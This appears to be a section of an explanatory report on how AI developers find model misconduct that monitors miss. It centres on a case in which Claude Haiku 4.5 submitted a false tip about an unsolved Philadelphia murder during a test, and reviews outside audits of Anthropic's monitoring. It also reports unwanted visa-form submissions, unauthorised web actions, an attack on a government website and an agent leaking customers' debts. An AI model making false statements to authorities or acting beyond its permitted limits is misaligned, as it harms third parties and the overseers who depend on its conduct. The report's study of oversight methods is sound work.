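On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the page described no suspect.

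Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The scope of the earlier searches probably explains much of the delay. The review that began five days after the tip covered cybersecurity evaluations, but this test involved ordinary web tasks. The later monitors covered unreleased models, but Haiku 4.5 was already public. Even a scan that picked up the test's internet traffic would have found a model visiting public websites, as Anthropic intended.

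The written instructions are another likely reason. They barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A flagging model that checked the transcript against this list could have passed the tip, just as the coffee company's judge had no category for cart errors. To flag the tip, the model would have had to count a false statement to the police as destructive or apply an unwritten rule.

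Finding a transcript also doesn't settle every question about it. Anthropic judged from the record that Claude had apparently been producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the company might revise this view after further analysis. The transcript could not show what had happened to the tip, so the police had to check their own records. They found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

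Anthropic described the case and other unwanted form submissions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step but submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page. Models also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку*. Anthropic ended the test that had produced the police tip, added a validation step for future tests, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

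### When people outside the company notice

Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. If someone had read it, they would have had little reason to suspect that an AI system sent it, because the name and contact fields were blank.

Outsiders with their own records and technical skill have done better. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*. Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents thought to be OpenAI's. The Insider's wording leaves the link to OpenAI uncertain, and an outsider with only a website's records will often struggle to tell whose agent visited.

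A post on OpenAI's Alignment Blog describes a method for finding problems that users reveal without reporting them. A model reads real conversations for signs that the user was dissatisfied, then works out what went wrong. It can identify failures that nobody had defined in advance, including some that the users had not noticed. The method is less suited to finding harm to other people. In the invoice example, the user might be delighted with the finished accounts, and the three customers whose debts the agent pasted into a search engine were not in the conversation to show any dissatisfaction.

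### METR's judgement of Anthropic's monitoring

Outside reviewers can examine a company's evidence before anyone has complained. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers three sources of catastrophic risk, including misaligned conduct by Anthropic's models in high-stakes settings. METR reviewed that part of the report in October.

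METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. It based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on safeguards and alignment training. It judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. METR had also seen examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

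Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR's review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. The questions about method matter more for monitoring. If the risk is low because models lack the ability to do great harm, it could rise with the next model even if the monitors stay the same. The assessment METR reviewed concerned July, and Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

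An earlier, more practical test was somewhat more reassuring. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its agent monitoring and found weaknesses, but concluded that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

Reviewers can also get a company to correct its claims. When METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report's public version. But outside review is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish. Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", the consultancy Accenture, will have access similar to an employee's, but Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business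 group with it.

### Comparing the four routes

| Route to an unflagged violation | Main strength | Main obstacle | Can it estimate the share missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Needs no guess about where violations are | Rarely includes a one-off event | Yes, for violations its reader recognises |
| Renewed search | Can cover every stored transcript | Finds only what the new detector looks for | Only a minimum |
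| Report from an outsider | Can expose conduct that no monitor covers | Someone has to notice and trace it | No |
| Outside review | Can question the company's rules and methods | The company controls access | Only if reviewers can sample or plant violations |

A 5% random sample would probably have missed the police tip, and a reviewer who did see the transcript would still have had to object to a form that the instructions allowed. Anthropic could have found the tip much sooner by searching every web test for submitted forms, which is easy once somebody thinks of it. An outside reviewer might have prompted that search by asking why the instructions banned purchases but not false statements.

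The routes work better in combination, because after finding one case by any of them, a company can search more widely for others like it. CAISI did this when it checked its own transcripts for a loophole that someone else had discovered in SWE-bench. A company can search only the transcripts it has kept. OpenAI's monitoring respects its agreements not to retain some customers' data, so it may have no old conversations from those customers to search.
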